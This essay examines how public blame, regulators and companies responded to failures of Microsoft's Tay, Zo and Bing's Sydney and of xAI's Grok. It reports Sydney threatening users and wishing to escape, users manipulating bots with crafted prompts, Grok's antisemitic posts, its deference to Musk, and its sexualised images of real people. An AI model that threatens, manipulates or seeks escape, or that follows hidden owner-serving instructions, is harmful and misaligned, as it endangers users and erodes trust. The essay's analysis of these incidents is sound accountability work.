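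Human approval offered another way to deal with what had gone wrong in Tay. Lauren Kunze, the chief executive of the chatbot company Pandorabots, told Quartz that her company's bots could remember details within one conversation, but that a person had to approve anything they retained for use with everyone. She said that trolls had organized several times to corrupt the company's chatbot Mitsuku and failed. A rule like this blocks the method Tay's abusers used and still lets users mention their religion. But Kunze had a product to sell, and human approval gets expensive at the scale of a bot like Zo, which Microsoft said had held over 100 million conversations.

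Tay may not have been the only reason for Zo's caution. VentureBeat pointed out that XiaoIce had recently been avoiding questions about Tiananmen Square, so Microsoft already had experience with forbidden topics. But when Quartz asked about Zo, Microsoft said it used "checks and balances to protect her from exploitation". That sounds like a lesson from the version of the Tay story in which users were to blame.

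### Sydney's first ten days

Microsoft announced the new Bing on 7 February 2023, with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at the event (Mollman, 2023). The new Bing added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to ordinary web search. Microsoft had both developed and deployed Tay, but OpenAI developed the model underlying the new Bing. Microsoft deployed it, first to a limited group of testers in more than 169 countries.

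Some users soon found Bing's chatbot hostile. It compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler and threatened to ruin another user's reputation by exposing personal information. It told a user who turned out to be a journalist that it felt "betrayed and angry", according to Prakash (2023), in *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing*. In the best-known conversation, which lasted two hours, the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine, and that it loved him. It also insisted that he was unhappily married. Roose wrote that the exchange had left him "deeply unsettled", and the newspaper put the story on its front page.

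Microsoft published its first diagnosis of the chatbot's trouble on the evening of Wednesday 15 February, and Roose's column came out the next morning, as GeekWire reported at the time. This order complicates the many accounts that treat the column as the cause of what Microsoft did next. *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* had already located the trouble in sessions of 15 or more questions. Long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the tone of the person writing to it. Microsoft thought it might need a tool that let users start afresh.

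Roose's readers didn't alert Microsoft to the fault, but they may have changed how seriously the company took it. In a post on Wednesday, Microsoft was still telling users that most of them would never run into the problem and that 71% of them had given the AI-powered answers a thumbs-up. It announced no limits then, but by Friday it had imposed strict ones. Even Wednesday's post could have been partly a response to Roose, since he had asked Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, to comment on his conversation with the chatbot, and the post mentioned that a few chats had lasted two hours. The record can't show how much of the pressure came from his column and how much from the other hostile chats that users had been posting all week.

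Critics blamed "Bing" and "Sydney" more or less interchangeably. Bing is also a Microsoft brand, which may have helped their complaints reach the right company. OpenAI joined Microsoft in reassuring the public, but only Microsoft could change Bing's limits.

Microsoft again attributed the failure partly to its users, writing that they could "prompt" or "provoke" the unwanted answers. But its tone was much friendlier than in 2016, when it had accused users of an attack. This time it thanked people for testing the limits of the service. It didn't apologize in this post or in the one that announced the chat limits, perhaps because it saw strange conversations as useful test results.

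### Caps, blocked words and a choice of tones

From 17 February, Microsoft limited Bing chat users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one answer. In *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, Microsoft justified the limits by saying that most people found what they wanted within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

After the fifth turn, the user had to clear the conversation and begin again. This addressed the causes Microsoft had named. A language model bases each answer on the conversation so far, so one strange or hostile passage makes another more likely, and clearing the text removes that influence. The cap left the model's tendency to produce such passages in place, but ended conversations before the behavior usually appeared.

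Microsoft seems to have added a second restriction without announcing it. On 22 February a reporter tested the chatbot for Bloomberg's *Microsoft Bing AI Ends Chat When Prompted About 'Feelings'* (2023) and found that it ended conversations when "feelings" or "Sydney" came up. Bing had suggested that she ask how it felt about being a search engine, but when she clicked on the suggestion, it declined to continue the conversation. She asked whether she had said something wrong and got several blank replies. When she asked to call it Sydney, only as a pretend name, it ended the chat at once. A Microsoft spokesperson said only that the company had updated the service several times in response to feedback and would keep adjusting its "techniques and limits".

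As with Zo, Microsoft made the chatbot avoid the subject of its last embarrassment, and the restriction also applied to harmless messages. It did less damage this time, because a user who can't ask a search engine about its feelings loses much less than a teenager who can't mention her religion.

Many users nevertheless wanted the old chatbot back. Some called the restrictions a "lobotomization", according to TweakTown's *Microsoft 'neutered' Bing Chat after its AI threatened to carry out revenge*, and Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reported a backlash on social media. Microsoft gave way on 21 February, four days after introducing the caps. It raised them to 6 turns a session and 60 a day, and wrote that it intended to bring back longer chats. It raised the daily limit to 100 on 24 February. On 8 March it allowed 10 turns a session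 and 120 a day, as Digital Trends (2023) reported. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, attributed the March increase to steady progress in quality.

Microsoft also announced a choice of tones in *The new Bing and Edge*. "Precise" gave short answers suited to search, "Creative" gave longer and chattier ones, and "Balanced" lay in between. This was a better answer to the backlash than a higher cap alone, because it offered something like the talkative chatbot to people who had enjoyed it without forcing it on those who wanted a search engine.

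Microsoft cited users' feedback when it imposed the limits, and thanked users for "passionate and super valuable feedback" when it raised the limits. Both statements may be sincere, but it is hard to attribute the final result to public blame, because some people were demanding restrictions while others wanted them removed, and the company ended up between the two.

### The complaints from India

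Three months earlier, on 23 November 2022, a user called Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum in India that a Microsoft chatbot named Sydney had become rude after she compared it to a robot. When she warned that she might report it, Sydney replied that nobody would listen to her and that she was "irrelevant and doomed". In *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*, Mollman (2023) couldn't confirm that the replies were authentic. But they look very much like those of February, and Sydney wasn't yet famous in November, so a hoaxer would have had no well-known example to imitate.

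Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely, according to Semafor. The customer service representative on the forum didn't understand the complaint and asked whether it was about Bing. After the scandal broke, Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, tweeted that the company had run Sydney in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback" of this kind. He then conceded that his team seemed to have missed some complaints.

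On this evidence, the complaints failed because they never reached anyone who could act. The support agent didn't recognize "Sydney", an internal code name, and so couldn't connect Gupta's complaint to a product or to the people responsible for it. When the name appeared in a newspaper three months later, it reached the company's chief technology officer.

Later evidence suggests that some people with authority knew about Bing's strange behavior before its wider release. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft says they set up in 2021 to review powerful models before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested the new Bing in India without the board's approval. He said the board learned of the tests through reports that Bing was acting strangely toward users, and then did nothing to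 stop a wider release. His account was partly secondhand. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, disputed it in NZ Herald's version of the article and said the tests in India hadn't used any OpenAI model.

Microsoft has since changed its position on at least part of this. A later version of the article, reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2024), says that Shaw "initially denied" the claims. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) reports that Microsoft confirmed it had used GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, after The New Yorker published an investigation in April 2026. The phrase "initially denied" in the 2024 version suggests that Microsoft may have confirmed this earlier. According to Madhyamam's summary, OpenAI had advised against the test, and a researcher there, Jacob Hilton, described the breach as "kind of completely ignored".

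OpenAI reportedly also warned Microsoft before the February launch that it might take time to reduce the chatbot's inaccurate and strange answers. Microsoft went ahead anyway, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in IANS's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (2023).

If these accounts are right, a lack of information explains only part of the failure, because people who could have objected knew of the problem and the launch still went ahead. Delaying it clearly risked losing ground to Google, which was bringing out its own chatbot, Bard, in the same week. Complaints on an Indian support forum did Microsoft almost no harm. Roose's column and the other published chats were more damaging, and Microsoft restricted the product within days. This contrast supports the view that public blame works by putting pressure on developers.

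A more charitable explanation is that a few forum posts are weak evidence about a product, because every large company receives strange complaints and most of them lead nowhere. By mid-February, many people had independently encountered the same behavior and several had published their conversations, so the engineers had better evidence as well as a stronger motive to act. Semafor's reporter thought that executives could be forgiven for not reading a few posts, but that they should have known chatbots misbehave, especially when users provoke them. After Tay, Microsoft perhaps had more reason to know this than any other company.

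### Later personas and the coverage of Sydney

Microsoft raised the turn limits and renamed the chatbot Copilot, but odd personas didn't disappear entirely. In February 2024, users circulated a prompt that got Copilot to call itself SupremacyAGI and demand that they worship it. Microsoft called this an exploit and said it had added precautions. The episode is a weaker example of recurrence than it seems, because these users set out to produce the persona with a specially written prompt, whereas Sydney could appear in a long conversation without one. Still, a year after the first fix, users could again get a grandiose and threatening character from a Microsoft product, and the company again pointed to how people had used it.

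Public criticism of Sydney may also have influenced other companies' chatbots. After February 2023, the web text that companies use to train their models included many articles about Sydney and Roose. In August 2024, Roose wrote in The New York Times that chatbots from other companies had become hostile to him. Meta's Llama 3, for instance, had answered a question about him with a long rant that ended in a declaration of hatred. He suspected that the models had learned from the coverage to associate his name with Sydney's downfall.

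His explanation is plausible, but it rests on a handful of answers about one journalist, and outsiders couldn't inspect the training data to check it. If it is right, an article that reproduces a chatbot's threats may become an example for a later model to imitate, a side effect that complaints about other products don't have. The companies can filter such text out or train their models not to follow it, but critics can do little about it except quote less.

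### What Microsoft learned from Tay

Microsoft executives say that Tay changed the company. Scott called it a catalyzing event on the podcast Hard Fork in February 2023, and said that Microsoft then had to solve "all of these problems" to avoid similar mistakes. A spokesperson told Semafor that past lessons had helped shape the company's AI principles. In 2022 Microsoft published a 27-page document on how it would apply those principles. Brad Smith, its president, said that researchers, policy experts and engineers had studied the new chatbot's potential harms before its release.

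In 2023, Microsoft gave the new Bing to a limited group first, whereas it had opened Tay to anyone on Twitter. Bing's answers appeared in private conversations and reached a wider audience only when someone published them. Strangers also did not manage to teach Bing slurs that it then repeated to everyone else, which had been the main problem with Tay. Microsoft had evidently dealt with that specific vulnerability, as Lee had promised.

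Microsoft also drew the more questionable lesson from Tay that, as Lee wrote in his apology, to do AI right a company must "iterate with many people and often in public forums", though with great caution. Microsoft used the same idea as a defense in 2023, writing in its post of 15 February that this work "can't be done solely in the lab". Scott told Roose that conversations like Roose's "would be impossible to discover in the lab", and Mehdi told Axios that nobody can build the perfect product in a lab. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* cites Mehdi's remark as an example of companies testing "in the wild".

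Gupta's complaint makes that defense look weak. A trial with real users in India had revealed Sydney's hostility months before the launch, though Scott may well have been right that laboratory tests wouldn't have found it. Testing in public had worked as Lee said it should, but Microsoft then released the chatbot without fixing the problem. It lacked a step after testing in which someone with the power to delay a launch would collect the complaints and recognize their importance.

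The Deployment Safety Board could in principle have provided that step, but by Kokotajlo's account, Microsoft bypassed it for the test in India and the board didn't intervene afterwards. Reid Blackman, an AI ethics consultant whose opinion piece Semafor cites, argued that it was hopeless to expect companies to make large financial sacrifices that the law doesn't require, and that only new laws would help. Microsoft's record fits his argument fairly well. The repairs it made after each scandal, such as filters, caps and a smaller first release, cost it little. Delaying a launch during its race with Google would have cost it a great deal, and Microsoft didn't do so despite its experience with Tay and its own review board.

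## Grok's extremist posts and xAI's repairs

xAI's scandals over Grok's text are a better test than Microsoft's of whether public blame has a lasting effect. Microsoft's two scandals were seven years apart and involved different technology. xAI had three within five months of 2025, and the owner, the product and the social network where Grok posts stayed the same. By xAI's own account, each began with instructions that reached Grok from inside the company.

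### A prompt line that protected Musk and Trump

In February 2025, days after xAI released Grok 3, users of X found a line in Grok's public system prompt telling the chatbot to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the instruction. He said that an employee had added it without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI removed it once people pointed it out. In another post, he wrote that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet".

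This correction went unusually well. Users could quote the instruction they objected to, and a person had clearly written it, so nobody had to ask whether Grok itself was at fault. Babuschkin concluded that "the system is working as it should". But users found the line only after it had begun to affect answers, and deleting it didn't fix the weakness that had let a single employee change what Grok told everybody.

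### "White genocide" in unrelated conversations

Early on 14 May, someone at xAI changed the prompt again. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory that Musk has endorsed, when users asked about other subjects. A month earlier it had contradicted Musk, answering that no trustworthy sources supported his claim. xAI restored the old prompt within hours. By the next day, according to *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, Grok seemed to work normally but refused to discuss the theory. That was arguably a small overcorrection, since it had previously debunked the theory when asked.

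Someone later asked Grok how many Jews Hitler had killed. Its answer questioned the accepted figure of six million, saying "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". xAI attributed this answer to the same change.

In its statement of 16 May, the company called the change an "unauthorized modification". The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* points out that it had explained the February change in much the same way. xAI said that an employee had got around its review process, but it didn't identify the person or explain how the change worked. Grok said that its prompt had told it to accept the theory as real, but this was weak evidence because chatbots can invent such details.

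xAI went further than in February and promised three process fixes:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could give feedback on "every prompt change", in the words that IT-Online quotes.
- It would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without a review.
- It would set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems had missed, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

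These promises address the cause xAI had named, but that cause may have been incomplete. The February and May changes both moved Grok closer to Musk's interests or opinions. This doesn't show that he ordered either change. But if employees make such changes because they expect to please him, a reviewer with the same expectation may well approve the next one.

### From "politically incorrect" to MechaHitler

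In June 2025, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the US had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and vowed to change it. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), an NPR report, adds that Grok's answer was true. Like other critics of Grok, Musk blamed the chatbot by name in public, but he could also order the change he wanted.

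The events of July followed quickly:

- On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly".
- On Sunday 6 July, xAI added to the published system prompt. One new line told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided it could substantiate them. Another told it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased.
- On Monday 7 July, at about 11 p.m. in California, xAI updated the code behind Grok's account on X.
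- On Tuesday 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. After 16 hours, about as long as Tay had lasted, xAI disabled the account's replies. It also removed the "politically incorrect" line and began to delete posts.
- On Wednesday 9 July, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Linda Yaccarino, the chief executive of X, announced her departure without saying whether the posts had anything to do with it. xAI released its next model, Grok 4.
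- Late on Friday 11 July, already 12 July in Europe, xAI apologized through Grok's account for its "horrific behavior".

In one exchange, Grok wrongly linked a woman in an old screenshot to an X account whose owner had supposedly celebrated children's deaths in Texas floods. It then suggested that her Jewish surname explained her views. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, it named Hitler.

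### xAI's explanation and the reasons to doubt it

According to xAI's apology, the update of 7 July had accidentally restored "deprecated" instructions, which the company no longer intended to use. They came from code "upstream" of the chatbot, outside the language model. Staff then ran ablations, removing one part at a time to see whether the fault disappeared. They blamed the instructions to "tell it like it is" and not be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and language of the post Grok was answering, and to reply "just like a human" and be engaging.

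This diagnosis is plausible. A model that answers a post on X also receives the earlier posts in the thread. If an extremist wrote some of them, an instruction to match the tone amounts to a request for more extremism. NPR found neo-Nazi accounts goading Grok in this way. The timing also fits, since Grok's worst posts came within hours of the update.

However, the programmer Simon Willison noticed in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people who are politically correct doesn't appear in xAI's published prompt history. The line may have been in code that xAI never released, so its absence doesn't necessarily mean the company invented it. If so, the published prompt contained only some of the instructions xAI gave Grok, and the public had no chance to object to the part that did the damage.

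Musk's first explanation was also different: he said that users had manipulated a chatbot that was too eager to please. Engadget notes, however, that some of the Nazi references came without any such request. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reproduces a third account, from 13 July, in which Musk complained that the internet contains a great deal of left-wing nonsense, less right-wing nonsense and little in between. The training data may well explain how Grok was able to write like a neo-Nazi, but it doesn't easily explain why Grok did so on 8 July in particular, because xAI had changed Grok's instructions that week while the text of the internet had stayed the same.

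The most serious reason for doubt is that the old instructions closely resembled the new ones. xAI said that a line about offending the politically correct had returned by accident, one day after the company deliberately published a line in favor of politically incorrect claims. The company had been moving in this direction for some time. In May, according to Fortune (2025), the prompt had only warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* therefore traces the whole affair to Musk's attempt to build his politics into the model. On this view, the accident only strengthened a tendency that the company wanted. Requiring politically incorrect claims to be substantiated may not have helped much. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR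 that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts and that the changes seemed to have encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic content.

Within about a week, xAI restored the "politically incorrect" line to the prompt and added a demand for "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". It also instructed Grok to avoid engaging with users trying to provoke it. If the old instructions really caused the posts, xAI had no reason to keep the published line out. But a company that wanted an outspoken chatbot would have restored the line whatever had caused the scandal.

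### How mockery got back into Grok's answers

Soon after xAI released Grok 4, users found that it could answer "Hitler" when they asked for its surname. xAI had already removed the old instructions, so this fault had a different cause. The company explained it on 15 July in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web, found the viral joke about "MechaHitler" and repeated it as a fact about itself.

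People who condemned or ridiculed Grok had thus supplied the material for its next offensive answer. Every headline and joke that paired the two names probably made a search about Grok's identity more likely to return them. Coverage of Sydney may have influenced later models through their training data, which takes months, but coverage of Grok affected its answers in about a week without any retraining.

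xAI's repair was another addition to the prompt. When a user asks about Grok's identity, behavior or preferences, the chatbot should now distrust outside sources, rely on what it already knows and avoid searching. The company later added the words "even when asked". This blocks the joke, but the instruction is broad enough to block accurate journalism as well. A user who asks Grok why it praised Hitler may get an answer that leaves out most of what reporters discovered.

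In the same statement, xAI addressed a second fault. When users asked Grok 4 what it thought about something, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what Musk or xAI had said. When Jeremy Howard, an Australian researcher, asked it to say in one word whether it supported Israel or Palestine, it looked through Musk's posts before answering, according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily. xAI added a line telling Grok to form its own view and not to adopt the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

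The company evidently didn't expect this line to be enough. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) quotes a comment in the new prompt that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". xAI changed the prompt within days, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it ever made the slower fix to the model.

### Governments and customers

A Turkish court ordered a block on Grok after the chatbot insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, his late mother and the country's founder, Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, but Turkey ultimately blocked only some of Grok's content. After Grok posted obscene remarks about Prime Minister Donald Tusk and other politicians, Poland's digital minister said he would ask the European Commission to investigate xAI. The French government later announced an investigation into whether Grok had broken the country's law against Holocaust denial.

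These measures are unlikely to explain why xAI stopped Grok's replies on the Tuesday, since governments were only beginning to react, but they may have encouraged the unusually detailed apology at the end of the week. Turkish and Polish officials objected mainly to insults to their own leaders, so xAI could have resolved much of their complaint by filtering those leaders' names, without addressing the antisemitism.

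The US government, the largest potential customer, reacted inconsistently, and the scandal didn't keep xAI out of government work for long. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, dropped a plan to give its employees access to Grok. But in the same month, xAI announced a contract worth up to $200 million with the Department of Defense. In January 2026, the department said it would bring Grok onto its classified networks. Under a separate agreement, federal agencies can now get Grok for a nominal price.

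### Pressure in the other direction

Some people enjoyed the extremist version of Grok. Andrew Torba, who founded the far-right social network Gab, wrote "Incredible things are happening" as the posts spread. After the repair, users complained that xAI had lobotomized Grok and called for the return of MechaHitler. Bing's users had complained in similar terms about Microsoft's limits on Sydney, and Microsoft relaxed them within days. xAI didn't bring MechaHitler back, and replies from Grok's account called the persona a bug. Many of the users who wanted it back were probably trolls, and nobody seems to have measured how many paying customers agreed with them.

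A larger and more influential group wanted something milder, a less "woke" chatbot. Musk, who was part of this group, had promised them one. To test how far xAI went to satisfy them, the New York Times put the same 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok. Its answers often changed after Musk had criticized them, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. For instance, Grok blamed the left for political violence after xAI added the "politically incorrect" line. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the newspaper's finding that, by 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion.

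So even the owner of the company couldn't steer Grok precisely with prompt edits. But his complaints about the chatbot changed the intended direction of its answers, while complaints about antisemitism got xAI to remove particular outputs and instructions. The preference also extends beyond the prompt to the labelling of training data. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* cites internal documents, obtained by Business Insider, that advise xAI's data labelers to mark examples of "woke ideology". The documents suggest that xAI wanted a chatbot that would sometimes offend the people most likely to complain, but not that it wanted the posts of 8 July, since they also tell labelers to avoid racism and antisemitism.

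xAI also sold offensiveness as a feature. In February 2025 Grok had an "Unhinged Mode", whose answers the company described as "intended to be objectionable, inappropriate, and offensive". The app rose to the top of Apple's app store after the release of Grok 3, though good reviews of the model may explain that better than the mode does. Still, xAI probably had less to fear from a scandal over offensive answers than its competitors did.

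### How Grok did in an independent test

The Anti-Defamation League, which had condemned Grok's posts in July, tested it and five other models between August and October 2025. The ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) describes more than 25,000 chats on 37 topics, which fell under anti-Jewish bias, anti-Zionist bias and extremism. The researchers tried to behave like ordinary users. They asked survey questions and open questions, held longer conversations, and asked the models to summarize documents and interpret images. People and AI systems assessed the answers. A model scored higher if it refused to go along with a hateful request and explained why, according to JNS's *Early enough to stop artificial intelligence from having social media's Jew-hatred problem*, which lists the overall scores out of 100:

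| Model | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Anthropic | 80 |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | 57 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 50 |
| Gemini | Google | 49 |
| Llama | Meta | 31 |
| Grok | xAI | 21 |

Grok therefore came last within months of the worst scandal of this kind since Tay. The ADL didn't publish a matching test from before July, so Grok may have improved and still been the weakest. The test also measures how well a model recognizes and rebuts hateful material from users, which is slightly different from the fault that caused the outcry. A model can do badly on the test without ever praising Hitler on its own. People disagree about which criticism of Zionism is antisemitic, and this affects part of the score.

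Llama scored only ten points higher than Grok but caused far less public anger. One likely reason is that Grok posts its answers publicly on the social network X, while most chatbots answer in private. xAI's repairs in July also focused on Grok's posts on X, but the ADL's results suggest that the model's weakness extended well beyond them.

### Later incidents

On 20 November 2025, users noticed that Grok had begun to praise Musk extravagantly, even in answers to unrelated questions. It rated him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Users then competed to get more absurd answers, including one that he would have risen from the dead faster than Jesus. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", and many of the answers soon disappeared. His explanation fits the answers from this competition better than the earlier ones that inspired it. The episode resembled an older fault, though not Grok's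 extremism. xAI had already dealt with a line that protected Musk, in February, and with Grok's searches for his opinions, in July.

The following month, Grok's sexualized images of real people caused a much larger scandal. In August 2026, users found they could get Grok to repeat text they had written, and they used this to make it post false and violent statements about Musk, according to IBTimes UK. Users had done much the same to Tay ten years earlier. Later that month, Grok also gave some users nonsensical answers, which The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) attributes to a technical glitch.

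In November 2026, Musk asked Grok about a meme that played down the Atlantic slave trade, and Grok judged the claims "mostly accurate". Another user then asked whether Musk was replying to a Nazi account. Grok answered yes and quoted several of the account's posts. *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026) takes its headline from the second answer, but the first is better evidence about xAI's repairs. Grok had again given credibility to racist material on X, this time by endorsing another person's claims rather than producing its own tirade. It may simply have given the answer that each question suggested, which is close to the habit that xAI had blamed in July 2025, but two answers are too few to tell.

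### What became of the promises

xAI had less than two months to carry out its promises of May 2025 before the July scandal tested them. The promised review was meant to stop employees from changing the prompt on their own. In July, however, the company didn't blame a rogue employee. It described an ordinary update with an unexpected effect, so the new check could have worked exactly as xAI intended and still made no difference. A test of what Grok would actually post after each update would have covered both cases.

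xAI kept its promise of constant monitoring poorly, according to its own timeline. The update went live at about 11 p.m., staff noticed the bad replies the next morning, and the company disabled the account at about 3 p.m. A team watching around the clock might have caught some of the posts overnight, when it was already daytime in Europe. xAI also let Grok keep replying for at least three hours after staff noticed the problem.

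Publishing the prompt worked better, because journalists could report the "politically incorrect" line within days, as Czopek (2025) did in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, and readers could see that people at xAI had made a choice. But the benefit was limited because some instructions were missing from the public collection. Willison recommended that xAI update the collection automatically whenever it changed a prompt, since its manual process clearly wasn't adequate.

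xAI kept publishing Grok's system prompts for a while. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) credited the company with regular releases. Of the eight companies it compared, only xAI and Anthropic shared their chatbots' system prompts at all.

xAI then apparently stopped publishing updates to Grok's prompts. In September 2026, the GitHub page of xAI (now called SpaceXAI) dated the last update to 18 November 2025, two days before users noticed the flattery of Musk, so xAI published no prompt change in response to it. The company had released at least four new versions of Grok since that update, and probably not all of them used the old prompts unchanged. Willison (2026) describes Anthropic as the only major AI company that publishes the system prompts of its chat products. Users caught the line about Musk and Trump in February 2025 because they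 could read Grok's instructions, but anyone who suspects a similar line today has to ask Grok, whose answer may be made up.

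## Grok's sexualised images and the action of regulators

Just before Christmas 2025, xAI added a button that let X users edit any image on the platform with Grok. Some used it to undress people in photographs without their consent, and people soon complained, according to an AFP report in Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*. Users only had to type a short request, and Grok's account on X posted the result. Most of the people in these images were women, and some were children.

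After Grok's extremist posts earlier in 2025, xAI had mostly apologised and edited prompts. Authorities had stronger legal grounds to act on the sexualised images, because many countries ban sexual images of children and intimate images of adults who haven't consented. But xAI also had a better defence, since a user had requested each image.

### How many images Grok made

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which studies online abuse, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days (Clubic, *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis*, 2026). It estimated that at least 23,000 of them showed children (Vergnolle, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, 2026). The CCDH extrapolated both figures from a sample of images it had classified.

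The research group AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that the group found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the generated images. Of these people, 81% appeared to be women and 2% appeared to be 18 or younger. Google's Gemini model estimated the ages from the pictures, a method that is unreliable for teenagers, and the youngest group included 18-year-olds, who are adults. By comparison, the CCDH estimated that children appear in just under 1% of the sexualised images.

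The Canadian Centre for Child Protection later searched through links that the CCDH had collected. It identified 65 cases in which Grok had made sexualised or exploitative images of children, some of whom the police already knew as victims of abuse. The Indian Express' *Despite pledges from Musk, child sexual abuse material persists on X*, which reprints a New York Times investigation, describes this work as a spot check, so 65 is a minimum and doesn't refute the much larger estimate. Whatever the exact total, a few skilled users defeating Grok's safeguards can't explain how many people were getting such images.

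### From the first complaints to a block

The events of the first month were as follows:

- **Late December:** Complaints spread, but X left the feature in place. At one point Musk joined in. Someone had used Grok to put the actor Ben Affleck in a bikini, and Musk asked for a version with his own head. He called the result "perfect", according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026).
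- **Start of January:** X warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it, as Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports. Musk issued a similar warning. X also removed the tab on Grok's profile that collected its images, which made them harder to find but didn't stop Grok from making more.
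- **5 January:** Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, contacted X and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting users. It also contacted xAI. In the same week, the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents on Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*.
- **9 January:** xAI limited Grok's image editing on X to paying users.
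- **10–11 January:** Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok.
- **12 January:** Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X. The prime minister, Keir Starmer, had called the images "disgusting" and "unlawful", as Gamereactor's *Ofcom escalates Grok probe* reports. California began a similar inquiry soon afterwards.
- **By 15 January:** X said it had taken measures to stop users from editing photographs into explicit images. Ofcom called this a "welcome development" but kept its case open, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*, a law firm's commentary.
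- **26 January:** The European Commission opened its own formal investigation.

For about two weeks after the first complaints, public anger produced only a warning to users and a hidden tab. X introduced its first limit on the feature on the day of Ofcom's deadline, and its first general restriction within three days of the formal investigation. The first limit, a paywall, was a weak fix. It reduced the number of people who could misuse the feature and made them easier to identify, but anyone willing to pay could still use it.

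This timing suggests that X responded more to legal pressure than to outrage, but it isn't proof, because the public was getting angrier over the same days and several governments were acting at once. Explanations of X's decision also conflict. The New York Times says that X stopped the images after a public outcry, CMS's lawyers point to mounting pressure from regulators, and Ofcom, which has an interest in claiming the credit, says the company acted after "engagement with Ofcom". The two kinds of pressure were also linked. Ofcom opened its investigation in response to widespread reports about Grok, so there might have been no deadline without the outcry.

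Later changes show more clearly what the regulator added to the public outcry. An update of 14 October 2026, which accompanies Ofcom's case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), describes new limits on the standalone Grok service, which people use outside X. xAI had stopped people with UK internet addresses from making, viewing or sharing pornography with Grok's image tools. It had also stopped its companion characters, such as Ani, from having sexually explicit conversations with UK users. Although the outcry was international, the company made these changes for the UK, where Ofcom had asked for them.

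Ofcom had little legal power over standalone Grok. It says it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images there because of gaps in how the UK's Online Safety Act covers chatbots. The company nevertheless restricted that service too in January, without being ordered to, blocking images of real people in revealing clothes such as bikinis. It may have done so because Ofcom was already investigating X and could fine it heavily.

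Ofcom also found a fault that had little to do with the outcry. It used its formal powers to demand information from X, and learned that accounts without a verified adult owner could sometimes open pornography that X was supposed to keep behind an age check. X fixed the fault immediately after Ofcom raised it. A regulator that can demand internal information may find faults that public blame can't correct because the public doesn't know about them.

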